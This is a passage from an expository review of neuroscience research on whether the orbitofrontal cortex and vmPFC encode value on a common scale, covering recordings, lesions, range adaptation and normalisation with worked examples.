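which is 8 per cent of what each cell is doing. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, report a proportion close to this. In recordings from the medial and lateral OFC of monkeys, activity was positively related to value in 53.8 per cent of neurons.

The BOLD signal therefore depends on the small surplus of cells whose firing rises with value over cells whose firing falls, and this surplus can differ between rewards. Suppose that 54 of the 100 neurons increase their firing with the value of money, and 58 with the value of food. Average firing then increases by 0.16 per euro for money and by 0.32 for food. A researcher comparing the two slopes would conclude that the brain gives food twice the weight of money, even though all 100 cells respond equally strongly to both and only four change direction.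 A steeper BOLD slope for one reward therefore doesn't have to mean that more cells are devoted to it.

Human fMRI studies nevertheless keep finding that activity in the vmPFC rises with value. Pessiglione and Daunizeau built a simple network to test whether this finding is compatible with the monkey data. One layer of artificial neurons encoded the features of an option, and a second combined them into a value. They considered only settings in which total activity correlated with value at between 0.05 and 0.1, as in their human recordings. In those settings, between 49.8 and 65.6 per cent of individual neurons correlated positively with value. Both kinds of data can therefore come from the same tissue. But because they selected settings that gave a small positive correlation, the simulation doesn't explain why more neurons in real brains increase their activity with value than decrease it.

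### Electrodes in human patients

Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for up to two weeks before surgery, while doctors look for the source of their seizures. These electrodes pick up the combined activity of tissue less than a centimetre across, so they don't show which cells are active, but they register changes within milliseconds.

In *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system*, Lopez-Persem, Bastin and colleagues (2020) recorded from 4,273 sites in 36 patients. All the patients rated how much they liked various foods, and 14 also rated faces and paintings. The researchers measured the strength of fast electrical activity, which they treat as an index of local neural firing. This strength varied with the value of food in 18 of 77 brain regions, including the vmPFC, the lateral OFC and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The electrodes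 did not cover the ventral striatum.

Lopez-Persem and colleagues then tested four properties that earlier fMRI studies had attributed to value signals. The most relevant here is generality, meaning that the signal tracks value across different kinds of item. Activity in the vmPFC and lateral OFC, analysed together, rose with ratings of faces and paintings as well as food, but less steeply for faces and paintings. A common scale would predict equal slopes if a given rating meant the same thing in each category, but the researchers point out that patients may have used the rating scale differently for each one. Patients only ever chose between items of the same kind, so the study could not check whether the signals matched how they would trade one kind for another. The finding is therefore evidence that value signals for different categories overlap, but not that they share a scale.

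The second property was automaticity, meaning that the signal appears even when people aren't asked about value. While patients estimated the age of the people or paintings, OFC activity still varied with how much they liked them. But the relation was negative from about half to three quarters of a second after the picture appeared, and only then became positive. In the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex, it was negative and did not later turn positive. The same liking for a face can therefore go with higher or lower activity, depending on the task and the time since the picture appeared.

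The two remaining properties also make the signal harder to interpret. OFC activity in the fifth of a second before a food appeared slightly predicted how highly the patient would rate it, so some of the signal does not depend on the food. The effect was weak and disappeared when the researchers analysed only the 14 patients who did the longer version of the task. Activity also increased towards both ends of the rating scale. Lopez-Persem and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign of confidence, because people are surest about things they love or hate. The same pattern appeared with estimates of age, which counts against salience as an explanation.

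A mixture of value and confidence can put options in the wrong order. If r is a rating from 1 to 9 and

activity = r + 0.2 × (r − 5)²,

then a food rated 1 produces an activity of 4.2 and a food rated 3 produces 3.8. An observer who took more activity to mean more value would conclude that the person prefers the food they like less. The numbers are invented, but any signal with a large enough confidence component will have this problem at the bottom of the scale.

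Another experiment recorded from more than 1,000 electrodes while patients chose between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. PsyPost's *Surprisingly widespread brain activity supports economic decision making, new study finds* describes the results from the 20 patients whose data were good enough to analyse. Money was the only reward, so the experiment can't show whether the signals extend to other rewards. If value signals are that widespread, most of them may have uses other than comparing options. Stott and Redish suggest, for example, that value could adjust how the brain processes sights or movements.

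### Changing the signal with electric current

Researchers can test the causal claim by altering the signal with an electric current. In the choice curve given earlier, a current could change either the value of an option or k, which measures how closely choices follow the values. Suppose k is 1 and a monkey is indifferent between two juices, A and B. If a current raises V(A) by one unit, the probability of choosing A rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the exchange rate shifts, so it takes more of B to make the monkey indifferent. If the current instead lowers k without changing the values, the exchange rate stays the same but the monkey chooses the less valuable juice more often. For example, if A is worth two units more than B, reducing k from 1 to 0.25 cuts the probability of choosing A from 0.88 to 0.62.

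Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. A low current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices in a predictable direction. A high current made choices more variable, which the researchers attribute to disruption of both the computation and the comparison of values.

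In the later experiment, reported in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without changing their values. Weak stimulation had raised values in the earlier experiment, so its effect must depend on more than the strength of the current, perhaps on its timing during the choice.

These experiments are good evidence that the OFC has a causal role when monkeys choose between juices. The predictable bias is especially informative because almost any interference with the brain might make an animal choose more erratically, but it is harder to see why it would make one offer worth more. The experiments don't show that choices depend on a shared code. The later paper links the causal effect to offer value cells, each of which tracks the value of a single juice. A stronger test of the common-currency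 hypothesis would stimulate the same cells while a monkey chose between very different things, such as a drink and the sight of another monkey, and check whether the current raised the value of both.

### Choices after brain damage

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments on how brain damage affects monkeys' food choices. A monkey eats as much as it wants of one food, then chooses between that food and another. Healthy monkeys shift towards the other food. Monkeys with damage to the central OFC shift much less, and among the other regions tested, only damage to the amygdala has a similar effect. Monkeys with central OFC damage still have their basic food preferences, become full, and perform normally on tests of working memory. They seem able to rank foods, but not to revise the ranking when their needs change.

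Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment in which Camille and colleagues offered combinations of foods to patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). The patients made intransitive choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, significantly more often than comparable people without damage. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that OFC damage disrupts "the very ability to compute and/or to compare any subjective value".

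This conclusion goes further than the result. Suppose that a person has a stable order of preference among three options but picks the better one in each pair only with probability p. A cycle can arise in two ways, with a total probability of

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

Someone who picks the better option 95 per cent of the time will produce a cycle in about 5 per cent of such triples. This rises to 16 per cent for someone who picks it 80 per cent of the time, and to only 25 per cent for someone who chooses at random. A patient whose values are intact but whose choices have become noisier will therefore produce more cycles. To tell this patient from one who has lost the values, researchers have to test whether the choices still fit a stable order after allowing for the noise.

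Vaidya and Fellows (2020) report in *Under construction* that several studies found more transitivity errors after damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the vmPFC and the OFC. But they also cite work by Yu and colleagues indicating that people can form coherent, transitive preferences without this region. In Vaidya and Fellows' own research, patients' judgements of how much they liked things were reliable, and patients chose between works of art no more randomly than other people did.

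The basis of the patients' judgements changed. When choosing between political candidates, they gave less weight than others to how competent a candidate looked, and about the same weight to attractiveness. When judging art, they gave less weight to emotion but normal weight to visual balance. Vaidya and Fellows also tested choices between invented objects. Patients did well when an object's value was the sum of the values of its features, but badly when it depended on a particular combination of two features, as the value of a left shoe depends on whether the right one comes with it.

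People can still rank unlike things after losing much of the tissue where the common currency is supposed to be. This is evidence against the view that orderly choice requires a value scale in the vmPFC. It is weaker evidence against the region having a causal role in healthy people, because damage is often incomplete and other regions may take over. The altered weights suggest that the region normally affects what people want. They fit the idea that it helps work out the value of complicated things at least as well as the idea that it stores the value of everything.

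### Value, or a map for working it out

Geoffrey Schoenbaum and his colleagues propose that the OFC represents the structure of an animal's task, meaning what situation it is in and what leads to what. The animal can use this information to work out value when it needs to. For example, a rat might learn to press a lever for food pellets and later become ill after eating the same pellets somewhere else. Nothing bad has happened to it at the lever, so a value learned from pressing would still be high. To avoid the lever, the rat has to infer that pressing leads to pellets and that the pellets lead to illness.

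This account fits the lesion results well. An animal without the map would keep the preferences it had learned but fail to revise them, which is roughly what monkeys with central OFC damage do. The account also allows for value signals in the OFC, because value is one of the main differences between situations in most experiments. Pessiglione and Daunizeau add that researchers can decode from OFC activity where a trial lies among the possibilities a task allows. When items vary along two dimensions, the activity shows a regular pattern similar to the one the brain uses to map physical space.

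The map account predicts that animals should not need the OFC for familiar choices. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, including Schoenbaum, switched off the medial OFC in rats choosing between goods, and the rats' choices did not change. Switching off the lateral OFC had also had no effect in the team's earlier experiment with the same task. The method worked, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task already known to depend on the medial OFC. However, the team switched off the two areas in different experiments, so each might have compensated for the loss of the other.

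Researchers on the economic-choice side, including Padoa-Schioppa, obtained the opposite result in mice. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020), they switched off the lateral part of the OFC while mice chose between juices. The exchange rates between juices changed erratically and choices became more variable. They also found the same three groups of cells as in monkeys, but the cells in mice represented options by location instead of by juice. The two sides used different species and tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The introduction to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes results from OFC lesions and inactivation as conflicting, and notes that interfering with several other brain regions also alters decisions.

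Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also reply that the OFC computes the identity of goods as well as their value. In an experiment by Tsujimoto and colleagues, monkeys followed a rule about whether to look left or right, and OFC activity varied with the side they had chosen. That looks like information about the task rather than value, but Padoa-Schioppa and Cai respond that the two targets differed only in location, so the side was the identity of the chosen option. This is a reasonable interpretation of one experiment. But if anything that distinguishes one option from another counts as its identity, most of what a map of the task contains would count too, and recordings alone could hardly separate the two accounts.

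Pessiglione and Daunizeau's network combines a map with a value signal. Its first layer represents where an option lies among the possibilities, as Schoenbaum's account requires, and its second layer turns that information into a value. In an extended version of the model, simulated damage produced intransitive preferences. If the brain works this way, the OFC contains both the map and the value signal, and the dispute is partly about which one an animal needs for a given choice. Devaluation experiments suggest that the map matters most when circumstances have changed, and the stimulation results suggest that value signals also influence ordinary choices between juices.

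### From monkey OFC to human vmPFC

Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the circuit his team stimulated in monkeys probably also underlies human choices between restaurant dishes, investments, election candidates, careers and spouses. Monkeys and people choose between simple goods in similar ways. But the monkey recordings that most directly support a shared code come from the central OFC, while in human imaging the common currency appears closer to the midline, in the vmPFC.

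The orbital and medial regions are not interchangeable. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that they connect to different parts of the brain and have few connections with each other. They suggest several reasons for the mismatch between monkey recordings and human scans. Corresponding areas may lie in different places in the two species, and monkeys train for a long time before researchers record from them. fMRI signals from the central OFC are also often weak or distorted, so scans may miss value signals there. In the medial OFC, activity related to value is hard to separate from activity related to bodily responses.

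Recordings from patients support the idea that fMRI misses some value signals. Lopez-Persem and colleagues found such signals in the human lateral OFC, where fMRI studies with similar items had not reported any. The lateral OFC and the vmPFC did not differ significantly in any of the four properties. The signal emerged in the lateral OFC about 0.4 seconds after the item appeared, and in the vmPFC after about 0.8 seconds. This would fit a sequence in which the lateral OFC computes an option's value and the vmPFC then uses it. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* proposes a similar division, with value in the OFC and choice in the vmPFC.

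Single neurons in the medial areas of the monkey brain respond to value too. *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry* reports cells in the medial OFC, central OFC and ventral striatum whose firing followed both the size and the probability of a reward. But these recordings tested how the cells combine two features of a reward, not whether they respond equally to different rewards of equal value. Monkeys could still revise their choices after eating their fill of one food when the medial OFC was damaged, but not when the central OFC was. If human brains are organised in the same way, the area that matters most for that kind of choice may be one that fMRI measures poorly.

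## Experiments that change the range, the menu or the goal

A single value signal for food, money and praise would let us compare what a person wants today with what they wanted yesterday only if the signal were stable from one context to the next. Experimenters test for this stability by keeping one option the same while changing the other offers or the task.

Several brain-imaging experiments have done this with money. The medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum responded more to the same result, such as winning 50 pence or winning nothing, when it was the best result the participant could have got. This could be evidence against stability, but winning nothing may really be worth more to someone who has just escaped a loss. An experiment can refute stability only if separate evidence, usually from choices, shows that the option's value stayed the same.

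### Readings from different ranges

Padoa-Schioppa (2009) studied how value cells in the monkey OFC respond when the juices on offer cover a wider or narrower range of values. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the finding that the cells' firing rate varies linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range. If the range doubles, each extra drop of juice changes the firing rate by half as much.

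Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that range adaptation occurs in offer value cells and chosen value cells, including those whose firing falls as value rises. They describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which some adaptation happened from one trial to the next, but full adaptation seemed to take at least 10 to 20 trials. Only about a quarter of the value cells in that experiment changed their slope significantly, so the effect may be weak or absent in many cells.

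If a cell adapts fully, its response as a share of its maximum is

response = (value − lowest on offer) ÷ (highest on offer − lowest on offer).

Suppose Anna's value signal works this way. On Monday a researcher offers her things worth between 0 and 4 euros to her, including a snack worth 3 euros. The response to the snack is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. On Tuesday the offers run from 0 to 10 euros, and a mug worth 6 euros produces a response of 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. The mug is worth twice as much to her as the snack but produces a smaller response, so a researcher who compared the two responses would conclude that she prefers the snack.

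A researcher who knew both ranges could reverse the calculation, multiplying 0.75 by 4 to get 3 euros and 0.60 by 10 to get 6. But this works only if the cells adapt completely. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, found that the cells adapted to both the highest and the lowest value on offer, but only partially.

Suppose Anna's cells adapt only partially, to the midpoint between the highest value of the day and 20 euros, the value of the best thing she ever comes across in such experiments. They would then treat 12 euros as the maximum on Monday and 15 euros on Tuesday.

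| Offer | Range that day | Worth to Anna | Reading with full adaptation | Reading with halfway adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack, Monday | €0 to €4 | €3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mug, Tuesday | €0 to €10 | €6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The readings in the last column correctly rank the mug above the snack, but they make it look 1.6 times as valuable instead of twice. To recover the true values, the researcher would need to know the two ranges, how far the cells had adapted, and what Anna had encountered before.

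The problem can also arise within a single session. According to Rustichini and colleagues, the cells for each juice adapt to the range of that juice but not to the range of the other. This strengthens the earlier evidence against a common scale among offer value cells.

### Range adaptation in brain scans

Cox and Kable (2014), in *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, looked for the same effect in people. Participants chose between a fixed immediate payment and a later payment that varied from trial to trial. The subjective values of the later payments covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. If the signal adapts, activity should rise more steeply with value in the narrow condition. If it uses a fixed scale, the slope should be the same in both conditions and activity should vary more in the wide one.

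The slopes were steeper in the narrow condition in all the areas that tracked value, but the difference was statistically significant only in the posterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum. No area showed a reliably larger spread of activity in the wide condition. These results fit range adaptation better than a fixed scale. The evidence is weakest in the vmPFC, where the slope was steeper, but not significantly so. Most versions of the hypothesis rely on this region.

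*Adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia, its change over time*, a 2024 study of patients and healthy volunteers, found the same effect in the right striatum. Activity rose more steeply with reward when the range was narrow, and the difference was highly reliable (F(1, 139) = 28.6). The evidence for range adaptation in the human striatum therefore comes from more than one experiment, though both of these used money.

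Adaptation also makes it harder to interpret experiments that compare the slopes for different kinds of reward. If the signals for food and money adapt separately, their slopes will match when the rewards cover similar ranges of value, even if the brain has no common scale, and could differ when one range is wider. To separate these explanations, a researcher could offer a narrow range of food and a wide range of money, then swap the ranges. The steeper slope should move from food to money if the signals adapt separately, whereas the slopes should stay equal if the brain uses a fixed common scale.

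### When the other options improve

Range adaptation depends on what has been on offer over a run of trials. Kenway Louie, Paul Glimcher and their colleagues argue that the response to an option also depends on what else is available at that moment. They propose divisive normalisation, in which the brain divides the value of each option by a total that includes the values of the others:

response to A = V(A) ÷ (σ + V(A) + V(B) + …).

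The constant σ keeps the response from reaching its maximum as soon as any option appears. Suppose σ is 1 and Anna sees a snack worth 4 euros next to a sweet worth 1. The response to the snack is 4 ÷ (1 + 4 + 1), or 0.67. If she sees the same snack next to a mug worth 10 euros, the response to the snack falls to 4 ÷ 15, or 0.27, and the response to the mug is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. A response of 0.67 therefore corresponds to 4 euros in one case and 10 in the other.

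*Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports divisive normalisation in that region, with a strength that depends on the choice context. But the cells that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded in the central OFC responded to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative was. The results may conflict because the recordings came from different parts of the OFC.

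Value signals depended on the menu in another way in a task that involved no choice. In *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022) trained two monkeys to watch for a change in brightness in one of two pictures. The monkeys had learned to associate each picture with a certain amount of juice. OFC activity mostly followed the value of the picture that promised more juice, even when the monkey was attending to the other one. The same picture might therefore produce a strong value signal when paired with one that promised less juice, and almost none when paired with one that promised more.

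Divisive normalisation doesn't change the order of the options within one menu, because the brain divides every value by the same total. But it brings the responses closer together as the total grows. Suppose Anna is choosing between options worth 10, 8 and 1 euros. The gap between the top two responses is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. If the third option's value rises to 7 euros, the gap shrinks to 2 ÷ 26, or about 0.08. Neural activity is noisy, so Anna should now pick the 8-euro option over the 10-euro one slightly more often, although neither option has changed.

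In 2013, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported this effect in both people and monkeys. Gluth and colleagues failed to reproduce it in two preregistered experiments published in 2020. They found that people looked more at the third option when it was more valuable, and suggested that attention matters more than normalisation.

The prediction is at least specific enough to be proved wrong, and another kind of rescaling predicts the opposite. If the brain rescaled values to the lowest and highest options in the current menu, the choice should get easier as the third option improved from 1 to 7 euros, because the gap between the top two would grow from 2 ÷ 9 to 2 ÷ 3. In other situations the two rules are hard to tell apart. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, a 2025 study of how people value single goods and bundles, notes that both rules predict a shallower response to value for bundles. The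 study presents single-good and bundle trials in random order so that participants' brains can't adapt slowly to one kind.

Past rewards may affect choices too. In *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process*, Khaw, Glimcher and Louie (2017) argue that normalisation explains why people's valuations adapt over time. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (2018) reports that the steepness of monkeys' choice curves changed with the spread of recent values. The size and direction of this change varied a good deal. A model that combines fast and slow normalisation explained the average effect and much of the variation, but it is harder to refute because it allows changes in both directions.

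### Choosing the worst item

In most experiments on value, participants choose the option they like most or dislike least. The option with the highest value is therefore also the one that best fits the goal, so brain activity that seems to track value might instead track how well an option fits the goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by asking people to choose the worst option as well as the best.

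Thirty people rated how much they would like to have various consumer products, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the scanner, they then saw sets of four products and hypothetically chose the best one 72 times and the worst one 72 times. The researchers examined activity in the parts of the vmPFC and ventral striatum that Bartra and colleagues identified in their meta-analysis.

Suppose Anna sees four products that she has rated 2, 4, 6 and 8. If she has to choose the best, she takes the 8, which is 4 points above the average of the other three. If she has to choose the worst, she takes the 2, which is 4 points below the average of the others. But choosing the worst reverses the order of the products in terms of fit with the goal, so the 2 is 4 points better than the average of the rest on that measure. A signal for relative reward should therefore be high when she picks the best and low when she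 picks the worst, while a signal for relative fit with the goal should be high both times.

Frömer and colleagues entered both of these measures in one analysis, together with the average reward of the whole set and its average fit with the goal. A positive coefficient means that activity rose with the measure:

| Measure | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen item compared with the others, by fit with the goal | 0.22 | 0.001 |
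| Chosen item compared with the others, by reward | −0.03 | 0.657 |
| Whole set, by fit with the goal | 0.16 | 0.015 |
| Whole set, by reward | 0.21 | 0.002 |

Activity in these areas was high both when people singled out a product they clearly wanted and when they singled out one they clearly didn't. Someone who took the signal at the moment of choice as a measure of desire would wrongly conclude that people wanted both products. The researchers searched the rest of the brain for a signal of relative reward and found none, even with a lenient threshold.

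The last row of the table qualifies the paper's title. Activity also rose with the average reward of the set under both instructions, and people gave higher liking ratings to sets with a higher average reward. Frömer and colleagues suggest that this signal reflects an automatic appraisal of the whole set that runs alongside the choice. The signal still tracks average reward when the goal changes, as the stability claim predicts, but an average over four products doesn't show which one the person wants.

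The signal for fit with the goal may also partly reflect confidence. Anna will be surer of her choice when the product she picks stands well apart from the others, whichever instruction she has. Frömer and colleagues accept this possibility. If it is right, the vmPFC could still contain a stable value signal for each product, but the activity a scanner measures would mix that signal with confidence. They also caution that single neurons might use a different code.

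Response times also depended on the goal. People chose the best product faster when all four were attractive and the worst product faster when all four were unattractive. A separate experiment outside the scanner produced the same pattern when people chose for real products, so the pattern doesn't depend on the choices being hypothetical.

### The value of an action or the value of a thing

A defender of the common currency could reply that the signal measures the value of a decision. If the instruction is to find the worst product, pointing to the worst product is the most valuable decision. Chan, Wong and colleagues (2026) interpret their results in much this way in *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions*.

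The 24 participants saw an option with four dials, each showing a possible number of points. One dial showed the number they would actually receive if they accepted the option, but they didn't know which. They could accept the option, spend one point to remove one of its dials at random and so reduce the uncertainty, or spend one point to reveal a new option. They chose each of these about a third of the time.

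The researchers estimated a value for each action from the participants' choices. The value of accepting was the points expected from the best option in view, and the value of looking for a new option was the average of all the options in the trial, including the hidden ones. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the value of whichever action the participant was about to take, accepting or exploring. In the intraparietal and anterior cingulate cortex, the signals for the two kinds of exploration stayed the same whatever the participant did next.

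Chan and colleagues conclude that the medial prefrontal cortex signals the general value of a decision, as the common-currency hypothesis claims. The result suggests that one region can signal the value of very different actions, though every action in the task was a way of earning points. It also means that the response to an option depends on what the person is about to do with it. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Trudel and colleagues in which vmPFC activity rose with an option's uncertainty while people were exploring and fell with it once they had stopped. Uncertainty is worth more to someone who is still looking for information, so the signal may follow value in both stages, but an observer would have to know which stage the person was in to infer value from it.

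An instruction can also remove a value signal. In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) found some value signals specific to options people saw and others specific to options they heard. These signals were absent when participants followed instructions instead of choosing by value. The book experiment likewise found no shared value signal during an unrelated counting task. But Lopez-Persem and colleagues found value signals while patients judged age.

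If the currency measures the value of an action under the current goal, it can still explain how people choose. But an observer can no longer use it to measure how much people want each option without knowing that their goal is to get the best one.

### Correcting for the range

Range adaptation could make a monkey's preferences depend on the range of amounts on offer. Suppose a monkey chooses between up to 2 units of juice A and up to 5 units of juice B. If the cells for each juice adapt fully to that juice's range, 1 unit of A and 2.5 units of B both produce half the maximum response. A monkey that only compared the two responses would be indifferent between these amounts. If the experimenter now offers up to 10 units of B, it takes 5 units to produce half the maximum, so the exchange rate should double from 2.5 to 5 units of B per unit of A. An experimenter could give such a monkey almost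 any preference by choosing the ranges.

Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions. In each session, a monkey chose between two juices in two blocks of trials, and the researchers halved or doubled the range of one juice from one block to the next. If choices followed the unadjusted responses, the exchange rate in one block should have been about twice the rate in the other. The average ratio was 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from 1.

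They infer that a later stage of the decision corrects for the adaptation. In their model, the connections from the value cells to the next cells grow stronger as the range grows wider. In the example, when the range goes up to 5, 2.5 units of B produce a response of 0.5, which the connections multiply by 5 to give 2.5. When the range goes up to 10, the response falls to 0.25, but the connections multiply it by 10, which again gives 2.5. The next cells receive the same input in both cases, so the exchange rate doesn't change.

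Rustichini and colleagues argue that noise explains why a brain would rescale its signals only to undo the rescaling later. Suppose a cell can fire up to 40 pulses per second and has to cover everything from sweets to a 40,000-euro car on one fixed linear scale. Its firing rates for two snacks worth 2 and 4 euros would then differ by only 0.002 pulses per second. Random variation would swamp that difference, and strengthening the connections afterwards couldn't recover it. If the cell instead adapts to a range of 0 to 4 euros, the rates differ by 20 pulses per second.

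The researchers proved that, for cells with linear responses, full adaptation gives the highest expected payoff in a simple model of choice that subtracts one input from the other. They also used the monkeys' choices to estimate the benefit of adaptation. On average, the monkeys lost about 5 per cent of the difference in value between perfect and random choices. Without adaptation, their choice curves would have been flatter. The estimated loss rose to 15 per cent with curves half as steep and to 55 per cent with curves a tenth as steep.

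In many of the sessions that Rustichini and colleagues analysed, an all-or-nothing response would have been more efficient, but the cells kept nearly straight-line responses. A researcher who knows the range can therefore still recover the sizes of values from them. For example, if 1 unit of A is always on offer and is worth 2 units of B, the monkey only needs to know whether the offer of B is larger than 2 units. The most efficient cell would be silent below 2 units and fire at its maximum above them, so it couldn't distinguish 3 units from 5.

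This reply means that orderly choices could still come from values on one stable scale, which could exist in the combined effect of firing rates and connection strengths. But the monkeys' unchanging exchange rates are separate evidence that the juices kept their relative value, which strengthens the case that the firing itself is not a stable scale. Electrodes and scanners don't measure connection strengths, so they don't record the corrected value directly. Rustichini and colleagues call firing rates "intrinsically ambiguous" without the correction and say future experiments should test whether it happens in the connections.

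The correction may also be incomplete or late. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that if the connections adjust more slowly than the cells, choices would be biased for a while after the range changes, which might explain some framing effects in human decisions. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (2024) links range adaptation in the OFC to a lasting change in choices. Two groups of 54 people considered gambles with different ranges of possible gains, and their loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, depended on the range.

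Uncorrected adaptation could produce such an effect. If possible gains go up to 40 euros and possible losses up to 20, a gain of 20 produces half the maximum response and a loss of 20 produces the maximum. A person who chose by comparing these responses would refuse an even chance of winning or losing 20 euros. If gains also went up to only 20, the same person would be indifferent to the bet.

*Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* (2021) finds that the utility curves estimated from monkeys' choices partially adapt to the range of rewards on offer, much as OFC neurons do. When choices and activity shift together, the activity may reflect a real change in what the animal wants, so this result doesn't count against stability the way the juice experiment does. But researchers can't always treat choices from one session as a fixed standard for checking brain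 activity in another.

A more stable signal might exist elsewhere in the brain. In *Double dissociation of value computations in orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate neurons*, Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found that OFC cells signalled the value of a choice relative to the values of recent choices, but anterior cingulate cells did not. Some anterior cingulate cells also combined several features of a decision in a single code, which the researchers describe as a common currency. However, according to Rustichini and colleagues, other experiments have found adaptation in the anterior cingulate, as well as in the amygdala and the cells that release dopamine.

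## Theoretical arguments over whether choice needs a single value scale

If monkeys keep their exchange rates steady while their value cells rescale their firing, then either a stable scale exists somewhere that electrodes don't reach, or there is no stable scale. Some theorists favour the second possibility. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, propose that the brain can work out values when it has to but doesn't normally use them to choose. Walasek and Brown, in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that a universal scale exists. Sripada wrote his defence of the hypothesis partly in reply to both papers.

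Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, in units that apply to goods of every kind. They don't deny that people have preferences, but someone may prefer oranges to apples because oranges don't turn brown, without assigning a number to either. They also don't dispute that brain activity for different goods overlaps, but they doubt that this activity encodes a common scale or that people use one to choose.

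### Correlates of value that may not be values

One of Hayden and Niv's examples is a honeybee swarm choosing a new hive. The swarm sends out scouts to inspect possible sites. The sites differ in about 20 features, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators, but a scout checks only three or four of these features, and not very accurately. It then signals to the other bees how good the site seemed, and the sites compete for supporters until one wins. The scouts' signals correlate with a site's overall worth, although no bee has worked it out. Hayden and Niv suggest that brain activity could correlate with value in the same way.

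Each scout combines several unlike features into one signal, and the swarm uses those signals to choose a site. A defender of the common-currency hypothesis could also cite this example, describing the process as a very noisy common currency.

Cells that seem to encode value might instead encode which option is present. Suppose a monkey learns that three pictures signal a small, a medium and a large drink. If a cell responds to each picture with random strength, its three responses can fall in six possible orders. In one order the responses rise with value, and in another they fall, so a third of such cells would look like value cells, split evenly between rising and falling. Real recordings also show a nearly even split between the two types.

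This explanation becomes less plausible as the number of offers grows. Ten offers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but still only two follow value exactly. The cells that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded tracked value closely across varying amounts of two juices. Random responses to individual offers would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

An offer value cell for juice A can track the amount of A, and even the monkey's attitude to risk, without reflecting what A is worth in units of B. Chosen value cells must reflect the exchange rate between the juices, but perhaps only after the monkey has decided, so the choice itself may not depend on a common scale.

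Hayden and Niv draw a similar conclusion from cells whose response to an option depends on the other options available. They argue that if a cell responds strongly to an option beside a worse one and weakly to the same option beside a better one, some comparison has taken place before it responds. The cell's response would then reflect a preference, and the inputs to that preference would still need explaining.

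Hayden and Niv also doubt that anyone could tell a neuron that encodes value from one that encodes preference. Doing so would require a case in which a person's preference changed but the value did not. Training can make people choose a snack more often without changing the snack, for instance by directing their attention to it. Activity in the OFC also changes, which Hayden and Niv treat as evidence against the value interpretation. A defender can answer that the person now wants the snack more, which seems right if subjective value means how much someone wants a thing. But this answer is informative only if the defender can measure wanting separately from the new choices.

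### Rules that avoid the trade-off

The "How else?" argument assumes that people need exchange rates to choose between unlike things. Hayden and Niv reply that many choices don't require them. A thirsty person choosing between an orange and a car takes the orange, while a person who has to get somewhere takes the car. When the options are close, people may use a simple rule.

One such rule is the priority heuristic. The chooser compares the options on the most important attribute and stops if the difference is large enough, and otherwise moves on to the next. Suppose Anna is buying a laptop. She compares prices first, and compares battery life only if the prices differ by less than 100 euros.

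| Laptop | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| X | €600 | 8 hours |
| Y | €660 | 10 hours |
| Z | €720 | 12 hours |

She picks Y over X because the prices are close and Y lasts longer, and she picks Z over Y for the same reason. But she picks X over Z because the 120-euro price difference is too large to ignore. She never decides what an hour of battery life is worth. Her choices are repeatable but form a cycle, so no fixed set of values could produce them.

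People sometimes choose in cycles. In laboratory studies where participants decide which information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before turning to the next, instead of evaluating each option as a whole. This search pattern fits a rule like Anna's, although someone could compare attribute by attribute and then add up the results.

Sripada concedes that a person who follows such a rule doesn't choose directly by the value of the options. He places value one level up. People have many rules available and tend to use ones that suit the problem, so something must select the rule. In a model by Lieder and Griffiths, people learn how well each strategy pays in each kind of situation:

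worth of a strategy = expected benefit of the resulting choice − cost of the time it takes.

If weighing every feature of the laptops would bring Anna a benefit of 30 euros but take time worth 20, and the price rule would bring 25 but take time worth 2, she should use the price rule. Across four learning scenarios, the results favoured Lieder and Griffiths's model over three simpler accounts of how people select strategies.

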